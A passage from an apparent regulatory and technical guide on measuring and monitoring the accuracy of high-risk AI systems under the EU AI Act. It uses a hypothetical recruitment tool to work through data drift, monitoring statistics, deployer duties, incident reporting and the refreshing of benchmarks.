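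Kopanitsa measured calibration as well as AUROC. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 patients it gives a 30% risk later have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme, so the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

| System | AUROC before use | AUROC from month 6 | Slope before use | Slope from month 6 |
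|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk after CT or MRI scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In their first six months, the ward and sepsis systems still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their calibration slopes had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86. A recruitment tool could fail in the same way, still ranking the best applicants first while its scores gradually rose and more people passed a threshold of 50. An accuracy claim based only on ranking would not reflect this change.

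The loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. The missing inputs included recent vital signs and laboratory values that had not yet arrived. A comparable change for the recruitment tool would be an employer's new application form that no longer asks for dates of employment. The applicants would be the same, but the tool would have less information about them.

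The study has a single author, covers one organisation and does not name the systems. The fall in the diagnosis system's AUROC is small enough to be chance, and the associations do not prove that missing data caused the damage. The scan system does not fit the general pattern, since its AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.83 within six months, when its slope was still 0.95. Even so, calibration got worse in all four systems, and in three of them the fall in AUROC is too large to dismiss as noise.

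A system can even get better at ranking cases while becoming less useful. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which patients will need a hospital bed, using 133,814 visits to an Australian emergency department in 2016 and 2017. They then ran the model, without deploying it, on 455,496 later visits, quarter by quarter to the end of 2023.

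The unchanged model's AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its calibration error roughly quadrupled, and its forecast of how many beds the hospital would need was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The forecast had been almost exact for 2016 and 2017, but that baseline is flattering because the team had built the model on those two years. Retraining every six months cut the forecast error to 4.0 beds a day, still far from the original level. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19.

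In a non-medical example from *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged fraud-detection model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. The steepest drop came as the share of fraudulent cases fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. That decrease alone would lower F1 by only about a tenth if sensitivity and specificity stayed constant, so the cases themselves had probably changed too. Retrained models did somewhat better but also declined.

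### Feedback loops

In all these examples, the world changed for reasons outside the system. A system can also cause drift when its outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15(4) covers such feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after sale.

People can adapt to a model's outputs even when the model is fixed. Suppose applicants notice that a recruitment tool favours CVs that repeat the wording of the vacancy, and career advisers start to recommend this. Qualified and unqualified applicants then become harder to tell apart. Suppose also that 20% of 2,000 applicants are qualified and sensitivity stays at 90%. If specificity fell from 95% to 85%, the tool would let through 240 unqualified applicants instead of 80. Precision would fall from 82% to 60% and accuracy from 94% to 86%. The old benchmark would still show 94% accuracy, because its CVs were written by people who did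 not know about the tool.

Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models may still have to address feedback loops under paragraph 1, because a loop that reduces accuracy threatens the appropriate and consistent performance that the paragraph requires. This interpretation is convincing because paragraph 1 makes no exception for errors that a system caused through its own influence.

A feedback loop can also distort the evidence about a model's accuracy without making the model worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians act on a prediction and prevent the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment, and staff prevent this in 40 of them. The records then show only 20 correct warnings, so the model seems to have a precision of 20% instead of 60%, and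 this figure falls further as staff prevent more of the predicted outcomes.

The error can also go the other way. The 2026 sepsis study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the label that makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited because sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

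If employers interviewed only the applicants a recruitment tool ranked highly, new test data from those interviews would reflect the tool's own selection. This does not make a fixed model worse, but it can hide a decline in the model's performance.

### Stable models and misleading drops

A model trained on old data can still perform nearly as well as one trained on recent data. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained models on single years of Hong Kong hospital data, from 2008 to 2017, and tested each on patients from 2018. For predicting deaths, the model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The best result, 0.881, came from 2013 data, so more recent data did not always help. AUROC measures only ranking, however, and the Australian study shows that good ranking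 does not guarantee good calibration.

Koh and colleagues also looked at real shifts that did little harm. Models that classified product and business reviews as positive or negative often lost only a little accuracy on reviews from later years. The age of a test is therefore not enough to show that a tool has deteriorated, but an old test can't rule that out either.

Conversely, a lower score on new data does not prove drift. The new examples may be harder, as with ImageNet, or their labels may contain more mistakes. Suppose the tool is still right for 94% of applications, but the recruiters who mark a new test set make random mistakes in 5% of cases. The tool agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong:

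0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 89.6%

Measured accuracy falls by more than 4 points even though neither the tool nor the applicants have changed. If the old marks were equally unreliable, the two scores would be comparable, but both would be too low.

Training a second model on some of the new data can help separate these explanations. Koh and colleagues did this with records of police stops in New York, using a model that predicted whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. It did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Models trained only on those groups or locations did no better, so the team attributed the gap to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing, rather than to a shift. If the old recruitment tool scored 87% on recent applications and a trial version trained on others from the same period scored 94%, drift would be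 the likely cause. If both scored 87%, harder applications or unreliable marks would be more plausible.

Comparisons between models often survive a shift better than the scores themselves. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the order of the models barely changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well from the old:

New accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

The company could therefore place some trust in an old test when choosing between two language models for its tool, provided that neither is particularly weak on the new kinds of application. That trust does not extend to the accuracy declared in the instructions for use, because employers need to know how accurate the tool is rather than how it ranks. The model that came first on the old ImageNet test still came third on the new one, but its accuracy was almost 11 percentage points lower.

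## Measuring accuracy once the system is in use

To check whether the recruitment tool is still 92% accurate in 2029, the company needs applications from 2029 and correct answers to compare with the tool's. Applications arrive every day, but correct answers are harder to get because an employer who rejects an applicant never learns how that person would have done the job.

### Answers that arrive late or never

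People learn the correct answer only for cases that the system, or a decision based on its output, has selected. Researchers call this the selective-label problem.

In the earlier example, 200 of the 2,000 applicants were qualified. With the threshold at 50, the tool shortlisted 180 of them, along with 140 unqualified applicants. Recruiters who read only the shortlist find that 56% of it is suitable, but they never see the 20 qualified applicants below the threshold.

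Suppose a year later the tool finds only 100 of 200 qualified applicants and lets through 78 unqualified ones. Recruiters again find 56% of the shortlist suitable, although recall has fallen from 90% to 50%. The list is shorter, but that could also be because fewer qualified people applied.

How long the company must wait depends on what it counts as a correct answer. Its declared accuracy measures agreement with experienced recruiters, and a recruiter can read a CV and give an opinion in two minutes. Job performance takes months to assess, and can be assessed only for the people hired. It is closer to what employers care about, but it can't be used to check a figure that measures agreement with recruiters.

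### Obtaining the missing answers

In a random audit, recruiters read a sample of the applications the tool ranked low. If they read 200 of the 1,680 applications below the threshold and find two qualified people, the best estimate is that the tool missed about 17. But the 95% interval runs from 2 to 60, so recall could be from 75% to 99%. The company can narrow this range by reading a larger share of the applications just below the threshold, where qualified people are more likely to be, and weighting the results. If recruiters read one in four of these, each one counts as four in the estimate. Every low-ranked application must keep some chance of selection, or the audit could miss a whole group of wrongly rejected people.

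The recruiters should not see the tool's score or the employer's decision, since someone who knows that a CV scored 35 will tend to find reasons to agree. Two recruiters can mark each CV separately, and a third can settle disagreements. At €30 an hour, one mark costs about €1. Blind marking cannot correct prejudices that the recruiters share, and it requires people to read personal data for a purpose that applicants may not expect.

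Only limited randomised acceptance shows how rejected applicants would have done later in the process. The employer interviews a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants and treats them like everyone else. Each interview takes staff time, and giving these applicants existing interview places may displace more suitable people, so the employer should add places instead. Random interviews are much easier to defend than random hiring, particularly for jobs where a mistake could injure someone. Hospital staff could not ethically withhold treatment from randomly chosen patients to find out whether a sepsis warning was right.

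### Comparing the inputs

Because correct answers are scarce, many monitoring tools start by checking whether the inputs or scores have changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The company divides a quantity, such as the tool's score, into ranges. For each range *i* it calculates the share in the original test set, *eᵢ*, and the share this month, *aᵢ*:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

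| Score | Test set | This month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 25 to 49 | 34% | 36% | 0.001 |
| 50 to 74 | 11% | 16% | 0.019 |
| 75 to 100 | 5% | 8% | 0.014 |

The PSI is 0.056. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, but these cut-offs are conventions with no fixed relation to harm. Here, the share of applicants above the threshold has risen from 16% to 24%, so recruiters have 50% more CVs to read.

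The PSI is easy to compute and needs no correct answers. It can reveal a new group of applicants, a changed form or a field that has stopped arriving, but it cannot reveal concept drift, such as the new certificate rule for care assistants, because the CVs may look exactly as before. The PSI can also be very high while the tool is still accurate, for example if a new customer recruits only nurses and the tool ranks nurses well.

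Small samples also cause false alarms. If an employer receives 50 applications a month and compares them with the 2,000 in the test set across ten ranges, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. With 3,000 applications a month, the average is below 0.01.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A more ambitious method estimates accuracy itself from unmarked applications. AESIA's guide on robustness, discussed below, recommends one version, confidence-based performance estimation, for cases where the true answers are unavailable. It has three steps:

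1. On old marked applications, the company works out how often applicants with a given score were qualified. A score of 80 might correspond to a probability of 95%.
2. For each new application, it calculates the probability that the tool is right. This is the probability from step 1 if the tool places the applicant above the threshold, and 1 minus that probability otherwise.
3. It averages these probabilities.

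Suppose five new applicants have probabilities of 95%, 70%, 40%, 10% and 5%, and the tool places the first two above the threshold. Its decisions have probabilities of 95%, 70%, 60%, 90% and 95% of being right, so its estimated accuracy is the average, 82%. If more of next year's applicants are borderline, the estimate will fall, and no one needs to mark a CV to calculate it.

The weak point is step 1, which assumes that a score still means what it used to. The accuracy the company wants to know is:

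Accuracy = Σ *Q*(*x*) × *Q*(*y* = *f*(*x*) | *x*)

Unmarked applications provide information about *Q*(*x*), the frequency of each kind of application, but not about the other factor, the probability that the tool's answer *f*(*x*) is correct. Two years could have identical applications and scores but different standards for a good applicant. Any calculation from the applications and scores must then give the same result for both years, even if the tool is right 92% of the time in one and 60% in the other.

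An assumption about the shift can fill the gap, but the answer then depends on which assumption the company chooses. In the earlier example of label shift, the share of qualified applicants fell from 20% to 5%, and the share above the threshold fell from 22% to 9.25%. Suppose the company sees only this second change:

- If it assumes that people above the threshold are as likely to be qualified as before, it estimates a precision of 82%.
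- If it assumes that sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) are unchanged, it can first estimate the new share of qualified applicants as (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 5%. Precision is then 49%.

The second answer is correct here because the example was built that way. In practice, the company would need marked applications to find out which assumption holds. AESIA's guide also mentions that NannyML, a monitoring tool, claims to be the only open-source algorithm that fully captures the effect of data drift on accuracy. That claim could be true only for drift that doesn't change which output is correct for a given input.

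### How many marked applications a check needs

Marked samples avoid these assumptions but require enough cases. Suppose the company wants to detect a fall from 92% to 88%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy has not changed (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it has happened (80% power). For a test that looks for changes in either direction, the usual approximation is:

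*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / (0.92 − 0.88))² ≈ 405

At €1 per mark, labelling 405 applications costs €405, or €810 with two recruiters per CV. The formula treats the 92% as exact, but that figure comes from a test on 2,000 applications, so the company needs about 535 to allow for its uncertainty. It should also spread the sample over many vacancies. If errors within a vacancy have a correlation of 0.05, as assumed earlier, sampling 50 applications per vacancy would raise the 405 to about 1,400, while sampling five per vacancy would raise it only to about 490.

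The supply of applications is a bigger problem than the money. The table compares one employer that receives 50 applications a month with 60 such employers combined, assuming that recruiters mark every application and that 5% of applicants are over 55.

| Fall to detect | Marked applications needed | One employer | 60 employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% to 84% | 110 | 2 months | 1 day |
| 92% to 88% | 405 | 8 months | 4 days |
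| 92% to 90% | 1,540 | 31 months | 15 days |
| 85% to 81%, applicants over 55 | 663 | 22 years | 4 to 5 months |

A small employer can therefore detect a collapse in accuracy but not a gradual decline, and it can learn almost nothing about accuracy for older applicants. Even the pooled check for applicants over 55 would need a more reliable baseline, because the original 85% figure came from only 100 people.

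Pooling can hide a drop in accuracy at a single employer. If accuracy fell from 92% to 70% at one of the 60 employers, the pooled figure would drop by less than 0.4 points. The company should look at unusual employers separately, for instance those with a high PSI.

### Checking repeatedly without more false alarms

The 405 cases are enough for one planned check. If the company ran a separate test at the 5% level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%, even if the tool's accuracy never changed. Sequential tests keep the chance of a false alarm fixed no matter how often the company tests.

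One such test starts with a value of 1 and updates it after each marked application. If the tool was right, the company multiplies the value by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.957. If the tool was wrong, it multiplies by 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. Each factor is the probability of that result at 88% accuracy divided by its probability at 92%. The alarm sounds when the value reaches 20.

After 100 applications, the value would be 0.43 with eight errors and about 25 with 17. If true accuracy stays at 92% or above, the expected value never exceeds 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can check daily and stop as soon as the alarm sounds. If accuracy is 88% from the start, the alarm takes a little over 300 applications on average to sound, although it can take much longer in an unlucky run.

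The test detects a drop in accuracy more slowly after a long period of good performance. After 1,000 applications at 92% accuracy, the test's value will typically be around 0.0002, and it would then need about 1,200 more applications to detect a fall to 88%. The company could limit this delay by restarting the test every year. To keep the total chance of a false alarm over five years at 5%, it would have to raise the alarm level from 20 to 100, which increases the average wait for detection to roughly 480 applications.

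Unlike the PSI, this test can detect a drop in accuracy from any cause, including a change in the standard of judgement. It doesn't identify the cause, and it can miss a decline in a small group. It also depends on random selection and on marks as reliable as those used to calculate the original 92%.

### How often an alarm means lost accuracy

The drift studies described earlier suggest that changed inputs are an unreliable sign of lost accuracy. For the review models in WILDS, an alarm triggered by changed wording would often have been false. In Kopanitsa's four hospital systems, counting empty fields would have given better warning than monitoring patients' age and sex.

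An alarm can also fail if it tracks the wrong performance measure. For the Australian hospital model, an alarm triggered by a drop in average AUROC would not have gone off even as the bed forecasts got worse.

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms if real declines are rare. Suppose accuracy falls in 5 months out of 100. The detector raises an alarm in 4 of those 5 months, but also in 19 of the other 95 because of harmless changes. Only 4 of its 23 alarms, or 17%, correspond to a real loss. Testing 20 inputs, each at the 5% level, would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month if the tests were independent.

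When an input alarm sounds, the company should therefore mark a fresh sample from the affected applications rather than retrain the tool at once. It should also mark random samples when no alarm has sounded, because otherwise it will never learn how many declines in accuracy its detector misses.

### From logs to incident reports

The Act sets out a chain of duties, starting with logging. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, partly to support monitoring by providers and deployers. The Article, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the recruitment company must decide for itself what to log. Useful entries would include the software version, the score, the threshold, any empty fields and the recruiter's decision. The appliedAI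 Institute's *Record-Keeping* page notes that logging each use makes it possible to detect drift. But the recruiter's decision should not count as a correct answer, because the recruiter has usually seen the system's ranking.

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. The monitoring must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. It must also let the provider evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Waiting for complaints would not be enough, especially since wrongly rejected applicants rarely know of the error.

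The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Omnibus kept that duty but removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised template through an implementing act. The Commission must now publish guidance with a template, which, according to the recitals, is voluntary and more flexible for providers. The recruitment company may therefore design its own plan, but it must justify its sample sizes and alarm levels itself.

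The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73, so Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* timeline dates the monitoring and incident rules to 2 August 2026. That date probably has little practical effect for the recruitment tool, because the rules that classify it as high-risk, and the requirements its provider must monitor, apply only from 2 December 2027.

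The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out employers' duties. They must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and inform the provider "where relevant". If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority. They must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short if the employer assesses new staff after a year, because the scores would be deleted before the outcomes were known. The company can ask the employer to keep the logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

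If a provider has reason to consider that its system does not comply, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform deployers. The Act does not specify whether a fall in accuracy from 92% to 88% counts as non-compliance, but at the least the declared figure would no longer be true. The provider should use its monitoring plan to set the accuracy level that will trigger corrective action, before it has a commercial reason to choose a lower one.

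Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A decline in accuracy could be a serious incident if it led to unlawful discrimination against older applicants, but not by itself. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The period can also start when the deployer, here the employer, becomes aware, so the provider has less time to report if the employer is slow to tell it.

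After an incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A company could break this rule by retraining its tool overnight, even with good intentions. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, and consulted on them until 7 November 2025.

### Providers owe the claim, but deployers hold the data

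The provider declares the accuracy and must monitor it, but the employers have the applications, interview results and staff records. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 does not expressly require an employer to mark a sample of CVs. If the employer runs the tool on its own computers, the provider may see none of this data. If the provider hosts the tool, it has the applications, but data protection law may restrict how it uses them.

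The company can close much of this gap with a contract requiring each of the 60 employers to mark seven randomly chosen applications a month. That would give it 420 marked applications, enough for one check of the kind calculated above. At two minutes per CV, each employer would spend about a quarter of an hour a month. The employers would need common instructions for marking, and the company should check some of the marks itself, since an employer in a hurry might copy the tool's answer. Written records of the marking would also help the employers. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of monitoring and log retention among the things small deployers tend to lack.

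Results for sensitive groups are harder to collect. Since the Omnibus, Article 4a allows employers as well as providers to process special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. But neither may pass the data to other parties under this rule. An employer could calculate the tool's accuracy for each group itself and send the provider only the totals. If a small employer had only one disabled applicant in a month, even a total could identify that person, so the provider might have to rely on larger customers for this evidence.

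### AESIA's advice on monitoring

AESIA's (2025) tenth guide, on robustness, recommends that providers build monitoring dashboards into the system and set minimum acceptable values. When performance falls below a minimum, the system should alert a person and, if nobody responds within a safe time, be able to shut itself down. If the provider cannot restore the guaranteed level, it should correct the documentation and notify deployers. The guide is not binding, but this last recommendation follows naturally from the duty to declare accuracy, because an employer should not go on relying on a figure the provider knows is wrong.

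AESIA expects deployers to understand the dashboards, watch for differences between the training data and the data in use, and report errors. That goes further than the text of Article 26 and may be too much for an employer without statisticians. But its guide also recommends training and providing reports that an expert in the field can understand without knowing about AI. For the recruitment tool, a message that more CVs than usual lack employment dates would be more useful to a recruiter than a population stability index (PSI) of 0.3.

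In one example, an employee promotion system creates an alert for every employee it has less information about than average. Kopanitsa's results suggest that missing information is worth monitoring, but roughly half of all employees could fall below an average at any time. Creating alerts only when fields on a fixed list of essential fields are missing would produce fewer and more useful alerts.

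In AESIA's example of a system that detects false police reports, officers can enter the true answer when they find that the system was wrong, and the provider uses anonymised copies for later training. These corrections cannot be used to estimate accuracy, because they leave out the cases the system got right and the errors nobody noticed. If the system labelled a true report false and the police then dropped it, the error might never be recorded. To estimate accuracy, officers would also have to investigate a random sample of reports without knowing how the system had classified them.

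## Refreshing the benchmark and the attack tests

Monitoring can show the recruitment company that its tool has become less accurate, but it cannot test a new version before employers use it. The company needs a benchmark for that, and the 2,000 applications behind the declared 92% become less suitable every year. A benchmark refresh is the planned replacement or extension of test data and attack tests, in which the provider records each version so that results stay comparable. The Act does not use this term or describe the practice.

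### Reasons to refresh a test

A test can stop being good evidence because the world has changed, because the test has leaked into training data, or because developers have used it so often that they have tuned the system to it. The reason determines which new cases will help. If the job market has changed, only recent applications can test how well the tool works in it. If the test has leaked, other applications from 2027 would still work, as long as the model was not trained on them.

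Leakage inflates a score because the model can repeat answers it has memorised. Public benchmarks are the most exposed, since developers train language models on large parts of the internet. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Models did much worse on problems that appeared after their training data ended. On earlier problems, their scores rose with how often a problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code.

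A private test can leak too. A developer might copy the test folder into the training data, or the supplier of a hosted language model might train on the CVs the company sends it. Duplicate CVs are probably a more likely cause. People send the same CV to several employers, so a random split can put one copy in the training data and another in the test. The company should remove duplicates before it trains the tool.

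### How overuse inflates a score

Suppose the company builds 20 versions of the tool, each with a true accuracy of 92%, and tests them all on the same 2,000 applications. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the luckiest would score about 93.1%. Similar versions make similar mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. The effect is larger for small groups. If each version's true accuracy for applicants over 55 were 85%, and the test included only 100 of them, the luckiest version would score almost 92% for that group. The company might then wrongly announce that it had closed the gap between age groups.

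A statistician can correct for this if the company fixed its list of 20 versions before testing. The usual corrections fail when each result influences the next version, a practice researchers call adaptive data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading the results can become. The paper describes a simulation with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and an answer chosen as if by coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the features that seemed to predict the answer in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. This combination scored over 63% on the held-out cases because the analyst had already used those cases to choose the features.

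Their remedy, the "reusable holdout", puts a program between the developers and the held-out cases:

1. A developer submits a version of the system with an estimate of its accuracy, normally its score on the training data.
2. The program compares the estimate with the score on the held-out cases. If the two are close, it confirms the estimate and reveals almost nothing else.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, which was about 4 percentage points in the experiment, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise and deducts one from a budget.
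4. Once the budget is gone, the program stops answering and the developers need new data.

A language model that has memorised its training data would exceed the threshold almost every time and soon use up the budget. But the mathematical guarantee holds for estimates from any source, so the company could take its estimates from a test set that developers may see and use a secret set only to check those estimates.

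*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. Participants see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, they see their previous best again. Without such a rule, a participant can cheat by submitting many lists of random answers, keeping those that score above 50% and taking a majority vote among them. With 4,000 scored cases, 400 random lists are enough to reach about 57% on those cases, although the combined list is still right only half the time on any others.

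With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the inflation from this attack is proportional to √(*k*/*n*). Under the Ladder, the largest possible error grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Raising the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the inflation by 10 and the Ladder's largest possible error by about 1.26.

In ordinary use the effect is much smaller than these attacks suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants saw their scores on one part of the test data throughout, and their hidden scores on a second part decided the winner. In the competitions scored by accuracy, even the best entries usually scored less than one percentage point lower on the second part. The exceptions included one competition with only 90 test cases in the first part and another whose roughly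 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people.

One plausible explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their best one are already following the Ladder. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for a model's best settings. In about 40% of the searches, reusing the same validation data did at least some harm. The paper also cites theoretical work which found that overuse does less damage when a system chooses among many possible answers, but the recruitment tool chooses between only two.

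Overuse is therefore a weak reason to replace a test of 2,000 applications that a few developers have used 20 times. It is a stronger reason for small groups of applicants, and it would also be stronger if the company let an AI agent try thousands of versions against the same test overnight. That would be closer to Blum and Hardt's attack than to a Kaggle competition.

### What renewed benchmarks have shown

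On Dynabench, a platform that researchers at Facebook launched in 2020, people created new test cases by writing inputs that the current model got wrong. These inputs became material for the next round. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds. The method also can't measure ordinary accuracy. If the recruitment company collected 1,000 CVs because its tool had misjudged them, the tool would score 0% on them. Dynabench's approach suits attack tests better, because their purpose is to find failures.

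*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested directly for leakage and overuse with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021. In one of several checks of the match, people shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In another, volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were no harder.

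Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems, which suggests they had memorised some of them. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models could solve unfamiliar problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. A leaked test therefore does not always inflate a model's score, but the company cannot know whether it has until it tries a fresh test.

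White and colleagues replace about a sixth of the questions in their benchmark, LiveBench, each month and keep the new ones private for a month. They replace the oldest and currently easiest tasks first and aim for a success rate of 30% to 70% for the top models. LiveBench scores can't be used to track progress over time because the questions get harder as models improve. To keep models comparable with one another, White and colleagues planned to run at most 50 models on about 200 new questions each month.

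LiveBench still uses the same scheme, but its contents have changed. White and colleagues started with 18 tasks in six categories. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) analyses LiveBench results for 58 models on 21 datasets in seven categories. Average LiveBench scores from 2024 and 2026 therefore measure different things.

### A procedure for the recruitment tool

The company could renew its accuracy test once a year and also act on certain events:

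| Event | Accuracy test | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or retraining | Run the old and new versions on the same applications | Replay stored attacks on both versions; run a new adaptive test |
| New class of attack | No change, unless a new defence affects ordinary answers | Add the class to the threat model and write attacks for it |
| Drift alarm | Mark a fresh sample of the affected applications | No change, unless applicants seem to be manipulating the tool |
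| Incident | Mark a random sample of similar cases and report it separately | If an attack was involved, add it and variants of it |
| Change in another system that supplies the tool's inputs | Test the whole tool on files from the changed system | Replay attacks that depend on the file format |

The last event is easy to overlook. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarms. A planned update improves the first system's accuracy for elderly patients. The alarms may then work less well, because their maker tested them with the old ratings.

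For the annual refresh, the company draws 2,000 recent applications at random from all its customers. Having two recruiters mark each application blind costs about €4,000 in total. If the 60 employers together already mark 420 random applications a month for monitoring, five months of those marks would supply the new test at little extra cost, provided the employers marked them blind and the company has checked their quality.

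These 2,000 applications stay secret for a year. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends that researchers keep a test set in a "vault" until the end of an analysis. A colleague outside the development team could run each release candidate on the secret set and tell the developers only whether it clearly beats the current version. After a year, the developers get the set for everyday use, and a new secret set replaces it. If the language model runs on a supplier's computers, the contract should forbid the supplier from training on the test data. Zhang and colleagues faced the same risk with GSM1k and kept back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

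The company also keeps a fixed set of perhaps 500 applications from the original test. It runs every version of the system on this set to find cases that an older version judged correctly and a newer one gets wrong. The company should not use this set to calculate the declared accuracy, because the applications reflect the job market of 2027.

Attack tests need a similar mixture. A stored collection of attacks is useful for finding regressions but misses new attacks, so each refresh should include an adaptive test. The company then adds the successful attacks to the collection, which distorts later comparisons. If it adds 100 attacks because they worked on the old version, that version fails all 100 by definition. Any new version will probably look better on them, even if it is just as easy to attack in other ways. For a fair comparison, testers need to spend the same effort attacking both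 versions.

For every test version, the company records the dates and source of the applications, the instructions to recruiters, the stored attacks, the systems tested and the number of times it was used. The company should retire an application if a new law has changed the correct answer, the application has leaked or the applicant has a right to have it deleted. It should not retire easy applications, as LiveBench does with easy questions. If the tool makes 160 errors on 2,000 applications, its accuracy is 92%. Removing 1,000 applications that it always judges correctly would lower that figure to 84%, even though the tool makes the same errors.

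### Comparing results from different tests

Suppose the company refreshes its test in 2029 and releases a new version of the tool. It now has these results:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92% | 87% |
| New version | Not yet measured | 90% |

The published figure falls by 2 points, from 92% to 90%, although the tool has improved by 3. The old version's score on the new test explains the difference:

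90 − 92 = (87 − 92) + (90 − 87) = −5 + 3

The change of test lowered the score by 5 percentage points, and the change of version raised it by 3. Without the 87% result, nobody could tell whether the new version was better or worse.

Chance would not readily explain either difference. If each test has 2,000 applications, the 95% interval for the 5-point drop runs from about 3.1 to 6.9 points. The 3-point gain can be measured more precisely because both versions were tested on the same applications. If the new version corrects 140 of the old version's errors and makes 80 new ones, the interval for the gain runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. With a separate sample for each version, it would have run from about 1 to 5.

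The company should also fill the empty cell. A score of about 95% would mean that the new version is better on both old and new applications. A score of 92% would mean that it has improved only on the new kinds of application, which may be all the company wanted. If the score is 99%, the company should check for leaked test data.

Adding the 3 points to the old 92% and announcing "95% on the 2027 scale" would be unsound, because the same improvement can differ in size from one test to another. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 photograph test, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. By that ratio, a gain of 3 points on the new test would correspond to about 1.8 on the old.

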